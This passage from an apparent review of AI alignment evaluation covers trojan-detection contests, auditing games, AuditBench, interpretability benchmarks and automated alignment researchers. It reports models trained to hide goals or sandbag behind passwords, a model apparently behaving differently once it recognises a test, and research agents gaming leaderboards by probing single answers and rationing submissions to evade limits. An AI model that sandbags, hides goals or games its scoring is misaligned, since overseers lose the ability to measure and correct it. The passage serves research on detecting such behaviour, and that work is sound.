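One question is whether success on planted flaws carries over to flaws that arise in ordinary training. The DeepMind team is unsure about this even for work it admires. In one well-known exercise, auditors searched for a goal that other researchers had trained into a model. The auditors also had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that how easy a planted behaviour is to detect depends heavily on how it was trained in, and that more realistic training often hides it better.

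That counts against taking detection rates at face value, but the ranking of tools could still carry over to ordinary models, as the ranking of model designs did from ImageNet to ImageNot. Researchers could test this by collecting flaws that developers had found in ordinary models by other means, and giving those models to teams that don't know what the flaws are. If the tools that did best on planted flaws also did best on these, sceptics would have to accept that planted-answer tasks measure something useful. If the order changed completely, researchers could no longer use such tasks to choose between tools.

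The test would not cover flaws that nobody has found, or show that results on today's models apply to much stronger ones. For that, researchers would have to publish predictions before each new generation of models and then check them. A run of accurate predictions should move Bowkis and colleagues some way towards Carlsmith's optimism, while a serious failure without warning should move Carlsmith towards their view.

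The other question is whether safety scores can rise without models becoming safer. Sonnet 4.5's perfect result suggests they can. But Chen and colleagues report that gains on the benchmarks their automated researchers optimised also appeared on a hidden benchmark and in open-ended audits. Supporters of shared tasks should change their minds if models with better scores behaved no better in ordinary use, or on tests written later by people who had no part in the training. Critics who think the scores are meaningless should change theirs if the gains kept appearing in both settings, including when the models could tell they were being tested.

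Neither result would answer Dai's claim, which is about what leaders do once the measured problems really have been solved. Evidence that companies regularly hold back systems over problems that no benchmark measures would count against it.

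## Alignment tasks whose answer is known in advance

Since about 2020, researchers have run contests and published benchmarks built on planted flaws, which provide the known answers that alignment questions usually lack. Others have built common scores that compare interpretability methods on the same test, without planting anything.

### Hunting for planted triggers

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. An image classifier with a trojan might label photographs correctly unless a certain patch appears in the corner. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to see whether anyone could detect such models without knowing the trigger.

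TrojAI followed Charles Wayne's recipe closely. According to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), participants in each round received a set of models and used them to build a detector. A server ran the detector on separate test models and posted the result on a public leaderboard. The organisers also kept a further holdout set. One of the scores was the chance that a detector rates a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. NIST, which had refereed DARPA's speech evaluations, was on the team that tested the entries.

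The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022 and 2023, had few entrants compared with the Netflix contest. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), which describes a similar contest run by the European Space Agency, reports up to 18 teams in the 2022 detection track and five in the track on analysing triggers, all working on image classifiers.

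In a 2023 competition, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, each of which made it produce a specific output. Competitors knew the outputs and had to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the winning team's triggers produced the right output 98.7% of the time. But the team's recall, which measures how well the submitted triggers match the planted ones, was only 0.167, against 0.131 for the best baseline. Many different strings can force a model to produce a given output, so the winners could control the model without finding the planted triggers, and reporting only the 98.7% would have made the problem look solved.

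The contest therefore showed fairly clearly, though only on this narrow question, that the search methods of the time mostly could not work back from a suspicious output to the trigger behind it. A real attacker's trojan might be even harder to find, since the same paper suggests that the organisers probably made theirs easier to find than they had to.

Other researchers reused the competitions' data and task more clearly than they reused the winning methods. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* tested its own detector on the TrojAI and 2022 challenge data, and the European Space Agency set a similar trigger-finding task for forecasting models. The 2023 winners improved an existing search method, and the main lesson participants reported was about how to search for effective prompts. In the auditing studies of 2025 and 2026, researchers tried more than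 a dozen tools, none of them a winning trojan detector.

A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, tested whether interpretability tools help people understand flaws in an image classifier. The organisers started from an earlier benchmark of 12 trojans, which scored tools by whether they helped crowdworkers recognise the trigger. They added four secret trojans and revealed their triggers only after the contest. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports five entries and cautions that not all real faults in neural networks are likely to resemble trojans.

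### Auditing games

People who hunt for trojans know what kind of flaw they are looking for, but investigators in an auditing game may know only that something could be wrong. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that goal. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

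The result shows that an audit can uncover a goal that a model has learned to hide. Nobody could have shown this on an ordinary model, because there would be no known answer to check the audit against. The result is weak evidence of how often audits succeed, because the study used only one model and some of the auditors' solutions relied on searching its training data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the input contained a password. Because the password revealed what a model could really do, the referee knew which models were sandbagging. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 points higher with the password on at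 least one test, and the gain had to be statistically significant under McNemar's test on 100 examples.

The other three models were not sandbagging, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly.

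Innocent models matter because they make it possible to penalize a team that suspects everything. Marks's game had none. Taylor and colleagues required a winning blue team to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any innocent model was.

The tools failed in different ways:

- Reading transcripts and trying different prompts did not expose sandbaggers that the red team had trained to copy the answers of a weaker model.
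- Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger. They also raised false alarms over habits such as the double negatives.
- Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question brought every sandbagger up to its full ability. It sometimes improved innocent models too, so the improvement did not prove sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training before a test to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. The recommendation is useful but comes from one game, and the researchers say that ten models, counting a trial round, and one blue team are too few to estimate how often any method works. They have since published the models, so nobody can use them again as a hidden test.

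### AuditBench

Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. To compare tools under the same conditions, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and planted each one in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it.

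The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to list ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. Another language model compared the guesses with the answer key and recorded a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
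|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. User persona sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and prefilling sets the first words of the reply. Marks and colleagues used text completion and introduced user persona sampling in their 2025 work, so at least in this case, later researchers adopted methods from an earlier game.

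Tools that look inside the model did worse. On the easiest models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on the models with the strongest training against confession they lowered it by three to four points. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features, gave little benefit on average for any type of model, though they helped in particular cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with helped prefilling.

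Sheshadri and colleagues found several reasons why a tool that reveals a clue can lower the success rate. Agents given the plain text completion tool didn't use it at all in two-thirds of their attempts. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. When one model cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better agent might use the same clues better, so the table ranks the tools for this agent, and the ranking may not hold for a skilled human.

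The scoring also gives an agent ten guesses with no penalty for nine wrong ones, so a 58% success rate does not mean that the agent knew the answer 58% of the time. The scoring can be harsh too, because an agent gets no credit for finding a real fault in Llama that nobody planted.

AuditBench lacks the competing teams and hidden answers of the common task framework. One research group ran every tool, and it developed its tools on 12 of the 56 models. The group has released the models, the training data and the agent, so anyone who now reports a higher score will have had access to the answers. A contest would need models with new behaviours.

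### Do planted flaws stand in for natural ones?

The main objection to all these tasks is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their models. They cite a 2025 study by Julian Minder and colleagues, which found that narrow extra training changes a small and interpretable part of a model. A flaw that develops gradually over ordinary training might not leave such a clear trace.

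But planting can also make a flaw harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the models to underperform directly, so the models never had to write out reasoning about it that an auditor might have read. On the other hand, the hidden ability of a password-locked model may be easier to elicit than that of a model that underperforms to serve a goal of its own. Planting could therefore make an auditing tool look better or worse than it is, and the bias may differ from one tool to another.

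Evidence from natural flaws would settle this, but researchers have little of it. TrojAI's referees recognised the gap. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists separate experiments on how much the leaderboard's detectors overfitted and how well detectors work on natural trojans, neither of which a leaderboard score can measure.

AuditBench offers evidence on whether a tool that works on one kind of planted flaw works on another. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour in half the models with 40,000 invented documents describing it, and in the rest with sample conversations in which the assistant displayed it. Helped text completion succeeded on more than 80% of attempts at the document-trained models. On the models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and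 nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat.

Only the method of planting the behaviours had changed, yet the ranking changed too, unlike on ImageNot. Text completion probably scored well on the document-trained models because it gets a model to recite documents like those it was trained on. A natural flaw would not normally come with thousands of documents describing it, so that score probably overstates the tool's value in a real audit. User persona sampling shows the same weakness. It did well on AuditBench but didn't help when Taylor and colleagues tried it on their sandbagging models after the game.

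The objection is partly right, since we can't assume the success rates hold for ordinary models, and even the ranking of tools is doubtful. A planted task can still reveal a tool's faults, as when honesty steering produced false confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on several kinds of planted flaw, because nobody knows which kind is most like real flaws.

### Common scores for interpretability methods

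Researchers who study a model's internal workings face a similar problem, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. Like the DeepMind team, they had mostly judged sparse autoencoders by reconstruction scores. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders with better reconstruction scores are also more useful. They trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures.

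One measure of sparse autoencoders starts with a classifier meant to recognise people's professions that has also learned to rely on gender. The test removes a few of the autoencoder's gender-related features and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions, as it should if the autoencoder has separated the two concepts cleanly.

A design called Matryoshka did slightly worse than its rivals on the traditional reconstruction scores but best on five of the eight measures. That is good evidence that the field had been choosing designs by inadequate scores. Karvonen and colleagues also report that simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders on several of the tasks. At about the same time, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could get results similar to those of sparse autoencoders when detecting concepts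 under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench, notes that the benchmark has since added a measure based on their work.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call existing benchmarks such as SAEBench, which Chanin helped to build, too noisy to show which design is better. They generate artificial data from a known list of features, so they can check whether a design has learned the true ones. One design improved its reconstruction score by exploiting noise in the data, without learning the true features. The data is built to fit the theory behind sparse autoencoders, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing the test proves much less, because real models may not fit the theory.

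The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB*, comes closer to a common task. It uses four tasks and five language models, and has two tracks. In the first, a method must find the parts of a model that matter most for a task. In the second, it must find where the model represents a particular quantity. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw neurons in the second track, while a method that learns from labelled examples did best.

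The organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop then used the benchmark for a shared task with a public leaderboard. Entrants uploaded their results and the organisers scored them. For example, they tested whether a method had found the right quantity by altering that quantity inside the model and checking whether the behaviour changed as predicted. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well in the first track and that more flexible, non-linear methods brought large gains in the second. Like Wayne's evaluations, the leaderboard had begun to show other groups what to try next.

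### AxBench and the claim about steering

The best example of a shared test correcting a claim in this field concerns steering, changing a model's output by altering its internal activity. In 2024 Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to strengthen a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a model, and its answers shifted towards the bridge. Others reported using features to increase or reduce political bias. These results suggested that sparse autoencoders could be used to control models as well as describe them, but the evidence was mixed, and existing tests covered only a few methods on a small scale.

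Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, published a common test in January 2025. It works like this:

- Take 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features, for each of two layers in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.
- Give the model ordinary instructions and use the method under test to make it bring the concept into its answers.
- Have a language model rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept's presence, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency.
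- Combine the three ratings by their harmonic mean, which falls to zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

Each concept gets ten instructions. Half are for choosing how strongly to steer, and the other half supply the score.

In the simplest method, another language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, and this scored 0.894 on average. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model, scored 0.615. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.165, lower than the 0.239 from a steering direction found by simply subtracting the model's average activity on ordinary text from its average on text about the concept. Wu and colleagues' own method also scored lower than prompting.

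They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.695 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while a program that only counted words scored 0.914.

Wu and colleagues warned that the result was partly due to the automatically written labels, which tended to describe single words instead of broader ideas. Choosing features with labelled examples instead raised the detection score to 0.917 but left the steering score no better, at 0.157, so a feature that detects a concept evidently can't always be used to produce it.

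In the first reply, four months later, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that some features respond to words in the input, others affect the words in the output, and few do both. They turned up each feature while the model read a neutral phrase, checked whether the words connected with the feature became more likely, and discarded the features that had little effect. The table gives AxBench scores for one layer of the larger Gemma model.

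| Method | Reported by | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Wu and colleagues | January 2025 | 0.191 |
| Sparse autoencoder, same method rerun | Arad and colleagues | May 2025 | 0.293 |
| Sparse autoencoder, ineffective features removed | Arad and colleagues | May 2025 | 0.546 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | January 2025 | 0.602 |
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | January 2025 | 1.075 |
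| Steering trained to imitate prompting | Heyman and Vandeputte | May 2026 | 1.120 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to Wu's figure. Removing features raised the score by a factor of 1.9 over their own rerun at this layer, and by 1.2 at a later one. They suggest that the rerun scored higher because they drew different instructions, since Wu and colleagues had not released theirs, or because the language model's ratings were unstable. AxBench thus lost part of the benefit of giving every method the same examples.

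Removing features also removes the concepts attached to them, so the score of 0.546 covers only the concepts for which the sparse autoencoder had an effective feature, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. The 0.546 shows that some features steer reasonably well, but it overstates how well the method would work on a concept someone needed.

A second reply, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), took sixteen months to appear. It replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. On several subjects, the features then steered about as well as LoRA had in the results Wu's team reported. Prompting still did better, and its score also rose, so the new concepts may have been easier for every method. Choosing concepts that the features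 already matched also favours sparse autoencoders.

Jørgensen and Hansen also question the judge's ratings, because they found answers that were clearly about the right topic but that the judge had rated 0 for including it. A small trial with Danish students showed no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

AxBench's headline result that prompting beat every other method no longer holds. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a steering method to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's activity, and it outscored prompting on the benchmark for both Gemma models. The lead is small on the larger model, as the table shows. On the smaller one, the method scored 0.871 to prompting's 0.731, although the answers became less relevant to the instructions. The method does not use a sparse autoencoder.

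*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes AxBench's coverage because its concepts, taken from sparse autoencoder features, are often very specific, and its instructions are sampled instead of designed to test a concept. Researchers still use the benchmark. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), for example, uses it to compare two kinds of small add-on. It keeps the judge's prompts unchanged and chooses the training settings for each concept from the results on the other 499, so that no concept influences its own score.

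The original claim has become much narrower. Neither reply claims that sparse autoencoders steer as well as a prompt, and the argument is now about how to find the features that work. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual statistical ways of choosing them are still not the best. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a form of "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products. They think it is still useful in research, because researchers can check a feature's label by turning the feature up and watching what the model writes.

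## Safety benchmarks and automated alignment researchers

Most alignment benchmarks have no planted answer. They give an ordinary model questions or situations and score its behavior, so their value depends on whether a good score reflects safety or something else. The most likely alternative is general ability, since a more capable model gets more questions right, including many written to test honesty or ethics.

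### Safety scores that rise with ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety scores follow ability. Their title is a name for presenting an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. They compared 26 chat models of the time, including versions of Llama and Mixtral, in three steps:

- They scored each model on 12 tests of general ability, such as school maths and medical questions, and rescaled each test so that its scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
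- They found the weighted sum of the 12 rescaled scores, *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂, that spread the models out most. This sum is a model's capability score, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation between models.
- They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

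| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Recognising everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Making unbiased decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | HarmBench, three kinds of attack | −0.43 to −0.28 |
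| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | A sycophancy test | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that is useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −0.88 to −0.81 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it covered rose with models' general ability. A developer could raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety work. The sycophancy result is more worrying, since more capable models were more likely to agree with whatever the user believed. Scores on WMDP fall with ability by design, because the benchmark counts correct answers about dangerous science against a model.

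Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low, but their sample of 26 models is too small to support a precise cutoff. At that sample size, the 95% confidence interval for a measured correlation of 0.4 runs from about 0 to 0.7. The correlations near 0.8 are more clearly above the cutoff, because their true values are probably at least 0.6.

A safety measure can also contain ability in its formula. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For a model that always states the same confidence, the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, works out as

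(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose model A is right 95% of the time and always claims 90% confidence, while model B is right 70% of the time and always claims 70%. B is perfectly calibrated, but A scores much better, with a Brier score of 0.05 to B's 0.21. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy, while a measure that keeps only the calibration part of the Brier formula had a 0.20 correlation. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work for comparing calibration methods on one model, but object to using it to compare different models.

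A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with ability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, even if the improvement came from making the model larger. Ren and colleagues reply that if scaling will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that scaling won't fix. They recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with ability, and that developers claim progress on safety only when safety has improved more than ability.

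Those correlations need regular updating. In 2024, scores on the BBQ bias test correlated with ability at −0.37 for questions the passage leaves open and 0.77 for questions it answers. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy followed reasoning scores more closely than other bias test scores. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a 2024 figure may no longer hold.

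### What alignment benchmarks leave out

Vishwarupe and colleagues examined which aspects of good behaviour the benchmarks score at all. They listed eight that matter when a person works with a model over a conversation:

- clarifying vague requests
- letting the user control how the model reaches its answer
- helping the user check the answer
- remembering what the user said earlier
- keeping a shared understanding with the user
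- sharing the work of correcting misunderstandings
- adapting to the particular user
- working within realistic rules and workflows

Two coders from outside the team read the papers and documentation for 11 influential benchmarks. For each benchmark, they scored every aspect 0 if absent, 1 if partly covered and 2 if explicitly measured. They agreed on 92% of the scores. The researchers later extended the audit to 16 benchmarks.

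None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether a model helps users check its answers. Among the first 11, only τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools under set policies, got any credit for user control, with a score of 1. Four benchmarks designed around interaction did better, but each covered a different set of aspects. How people build a benchmark also matters. Chatbot Arena got partial credit on four aspects, while Arena-Hard, which uses questions filtered from Chatbot Arena, got partial credit on one.

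A benchmark isn't at fault for scoring zero on an aspect it never claimed to measure, and the audit doesn't show whether models behave well on any of the eight aspects. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested model behavior on a small scale, using 180 transcripts from three leading models. Instructions to help users check answers raised one model's rating to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's, so a test of one model with one prompt is weak evidence about the rest. None of the eight aspects is directly about deception or hidden goals, so a benchmark with full marks could still miss some of the failures that alignment researchers fear most.

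### Models that recognise a test

Every behavioural benchmark relies on the model acting in the test as it would in use. This can fail when the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.8%, and if it recognises them all, they will measure zero. Adding test questions would reduce the random error in these measurements but not the bias. Rebuilding the test set, as Recht's team did for images, might not help either, because the model may recognise the new questions by the same signs as the old ones, such as unrealistically tidy scenarios.

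Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost its perfect result on alignment tests when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested. Checking for this effect requires access to the model's internal activity.

A simpler method is to have another model read the test transcripts. Chen and colleagues used a scale from 1, for no sign of awareness, to 10, for a model that says unprompted that it is in a test and explains how it knows. Two released open models, from the GLM and Qwen families, averaged 1.000 and 1.002 before the experiment trained them further. They almost never mentioned a test, but they could have recognised one without saying so. The scale is more useful for detecting training that makes a model start to say that it suspects a test.

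Evaluation awareness also makes the correlations in the "Safetywashing" study harder to interpret. If more capable models recognise more often that they are being tested, their safety scores could rise with capability even if their behaviour in ordinary use stayed the same.

### Nine agents and one score

Automated researchers are AI agents that propose, run and score experiments with little human help. They need a score to work towards, and Anthropic chose a problem with an unusually clear one, weak-to-strong supervision. In this setup, a weak model labels examples and a stronger model trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. The weak model represents humans who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

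The score is the share of lost performance that the training recovers:

performance gap recovered = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the weak model's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and *C* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If *W* is 60%, *S* is 75% and *C* is 80%, the score is 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, which had to judge which of two chat replies people prefer, whether a maths solution is right, and whether a piece of code is right. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days, inventing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. Their best method scored 0.97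 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

The comparison gave the agents several advantages. They had far more working hours, could invent methods while the humans tuned old ones, and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set, so the agents' 0.97 partly reflects choosing the best of many attempts. This selection is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 0.97 and the humans' 0.23, especially since the method also did well on a task the agents had not developed it on.

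The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and ignored the weak model's labels.
- On the coding task, agents ran the code to see if it worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often right.
- Some trained many copies from different random starting points, kept the copy with the best test score and used it to train the next generation.
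- Some changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents discovered the simplest attack on a leaderboard without help: changing one answer at a time. The researchers had not predicted this or the agents' other tricks. A limit on submissions suppressed the tricks only when it was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. The team disqualified the entries it caught.

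The maths and coding shortcuts also worked on test problems from harder sources, because the same patterns held there. Wen and colleagues had included those problems to see whether methods worked on different data, but a shortcut could pass that check. They therefore did most of the agents' development on the chat task, which was harder to game.

They then tried two of the chat methods on the other tasks, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The better one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on coding. It relied on the strong model's own untrained judgements, which were much weaker for code.

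A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes the method in that trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the trial doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked on Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues suspect that the tested method didn't work because they had not drawn out the larger model's own preferences well enough, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

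### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner announced a broader experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current version drops "Reliably" from the title and adds "Well-characterized" before "Alignment Failures". It also says that the methods "largely" preserved the models' abilities, a qualifier missing from one passage of the announcement.

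Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten failures. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks it used but never saw the questions, and nobody told them about one further benchmark held back for each failure.

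| Failure | What the model does wrong | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | Conversations with false assumptions |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | A new family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it reads | Agents using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Unseen text adventure games |
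| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | Cases under European data law |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a proxy instead of what the user wants | Games that set reward against ethics |
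| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

Chen and colleagues admitted a benchmark only if its answer key was accurate and it ran within about 30 minutes. It also had to differ from the others in its subject, data, scoring or form of interaction, and the model's responses had to show the failure itself rather than confusion about the task. For each candidate, they read roughly 25 questions and 25 model responses. This check is likely to find common faults but can easily miss rare ones. A sample of 25 would have about a 72% chance of including a wrong answer if 5% of the answers were wrong, but only a 22% chance if 1% were.

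The held-out benchmark had to test the same underlying problem in a different setting. A benchmark for lying under pressure and one for lying on instruction would not make a fair pair, because the two behaviours may need different fixes. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out test was another part of a benchmark the agents were already optimising for, which is a weaker check than a new dataset.

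The score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that training closed, so raising a model from 60% to 80% would score 50%. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, and for all ten failures the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

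For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans never saw a score and could not revise their proposals. They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. They see the result as evidence for dividing the work, with humans choosing the benchmarks, agents finding promising methods and humans refining those methods.

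For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while proposals from six human researchers closed 20% on average. But the agents' average includes only the best method from each run, while the human average includes every proposal. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both methods trained the model towards its own honest answers.

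### What thousands of attempts do to a score

Agents can test hundreds of ideas in a few days, so repeated use can make a test unreliable much faster than it did when human teams shared a benchmark. Some of the resulting error comes from chance. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples, so if a model gets about half of them right, its score has a standard error of about 3.5 points on one benchmark and 1.8 points on the average of four. The best of 150 equally good methods would score about 2.65 standard errors too high, or 4.7 points, which is about 9% of the 50-point gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

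This is a rough upper estimate, since the methods were not equally good and were tested on the same questions. Luck alone could not produce an 82% result on deception, but it could account for a noticeable part of the lowest score, the 26% for sycophancy.

A more serious problem is that the agents may learn to score well on a benchmark without making the model safer. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving one team a single prompt-injection benchmark to optimise. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed 2.0% on a second and made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 11.9%.

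A repeat of the experiment had three teams work on three jailbreak benchmarks. Each team improved its own score, but its gains on tests it had not optimised for averaged close to zero. On two of the benchmarks, the highest scores came mostly from models that also refused harmless requests. One model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, below the 58% minimum for acceptance. Jailbreak scores had looked fairly independent of general ability in the "Safetywashing" study, but they could still be gamed.

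Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues took methods from different positions on the agents' leaderboard and tested each with Petri, an auditing program in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst response from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Position on the agents' leaderboard | Deception rating | Prompt injection rating |
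|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile (near the bottom) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. After that, the agents may have been fitting the benchmarks, as Goodhart's law would predict, or the small models may already have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. Chen and colleagues say that four methods on each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

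Their safeguards dealt with several tricks from the weak-to-strong experiment. The agents submitted trained models instead of lists of predictions, so they could not change one answer at a time. Before each training run, a monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The agents also had to describe each method before they knew its result and could not edit the description afterwards.

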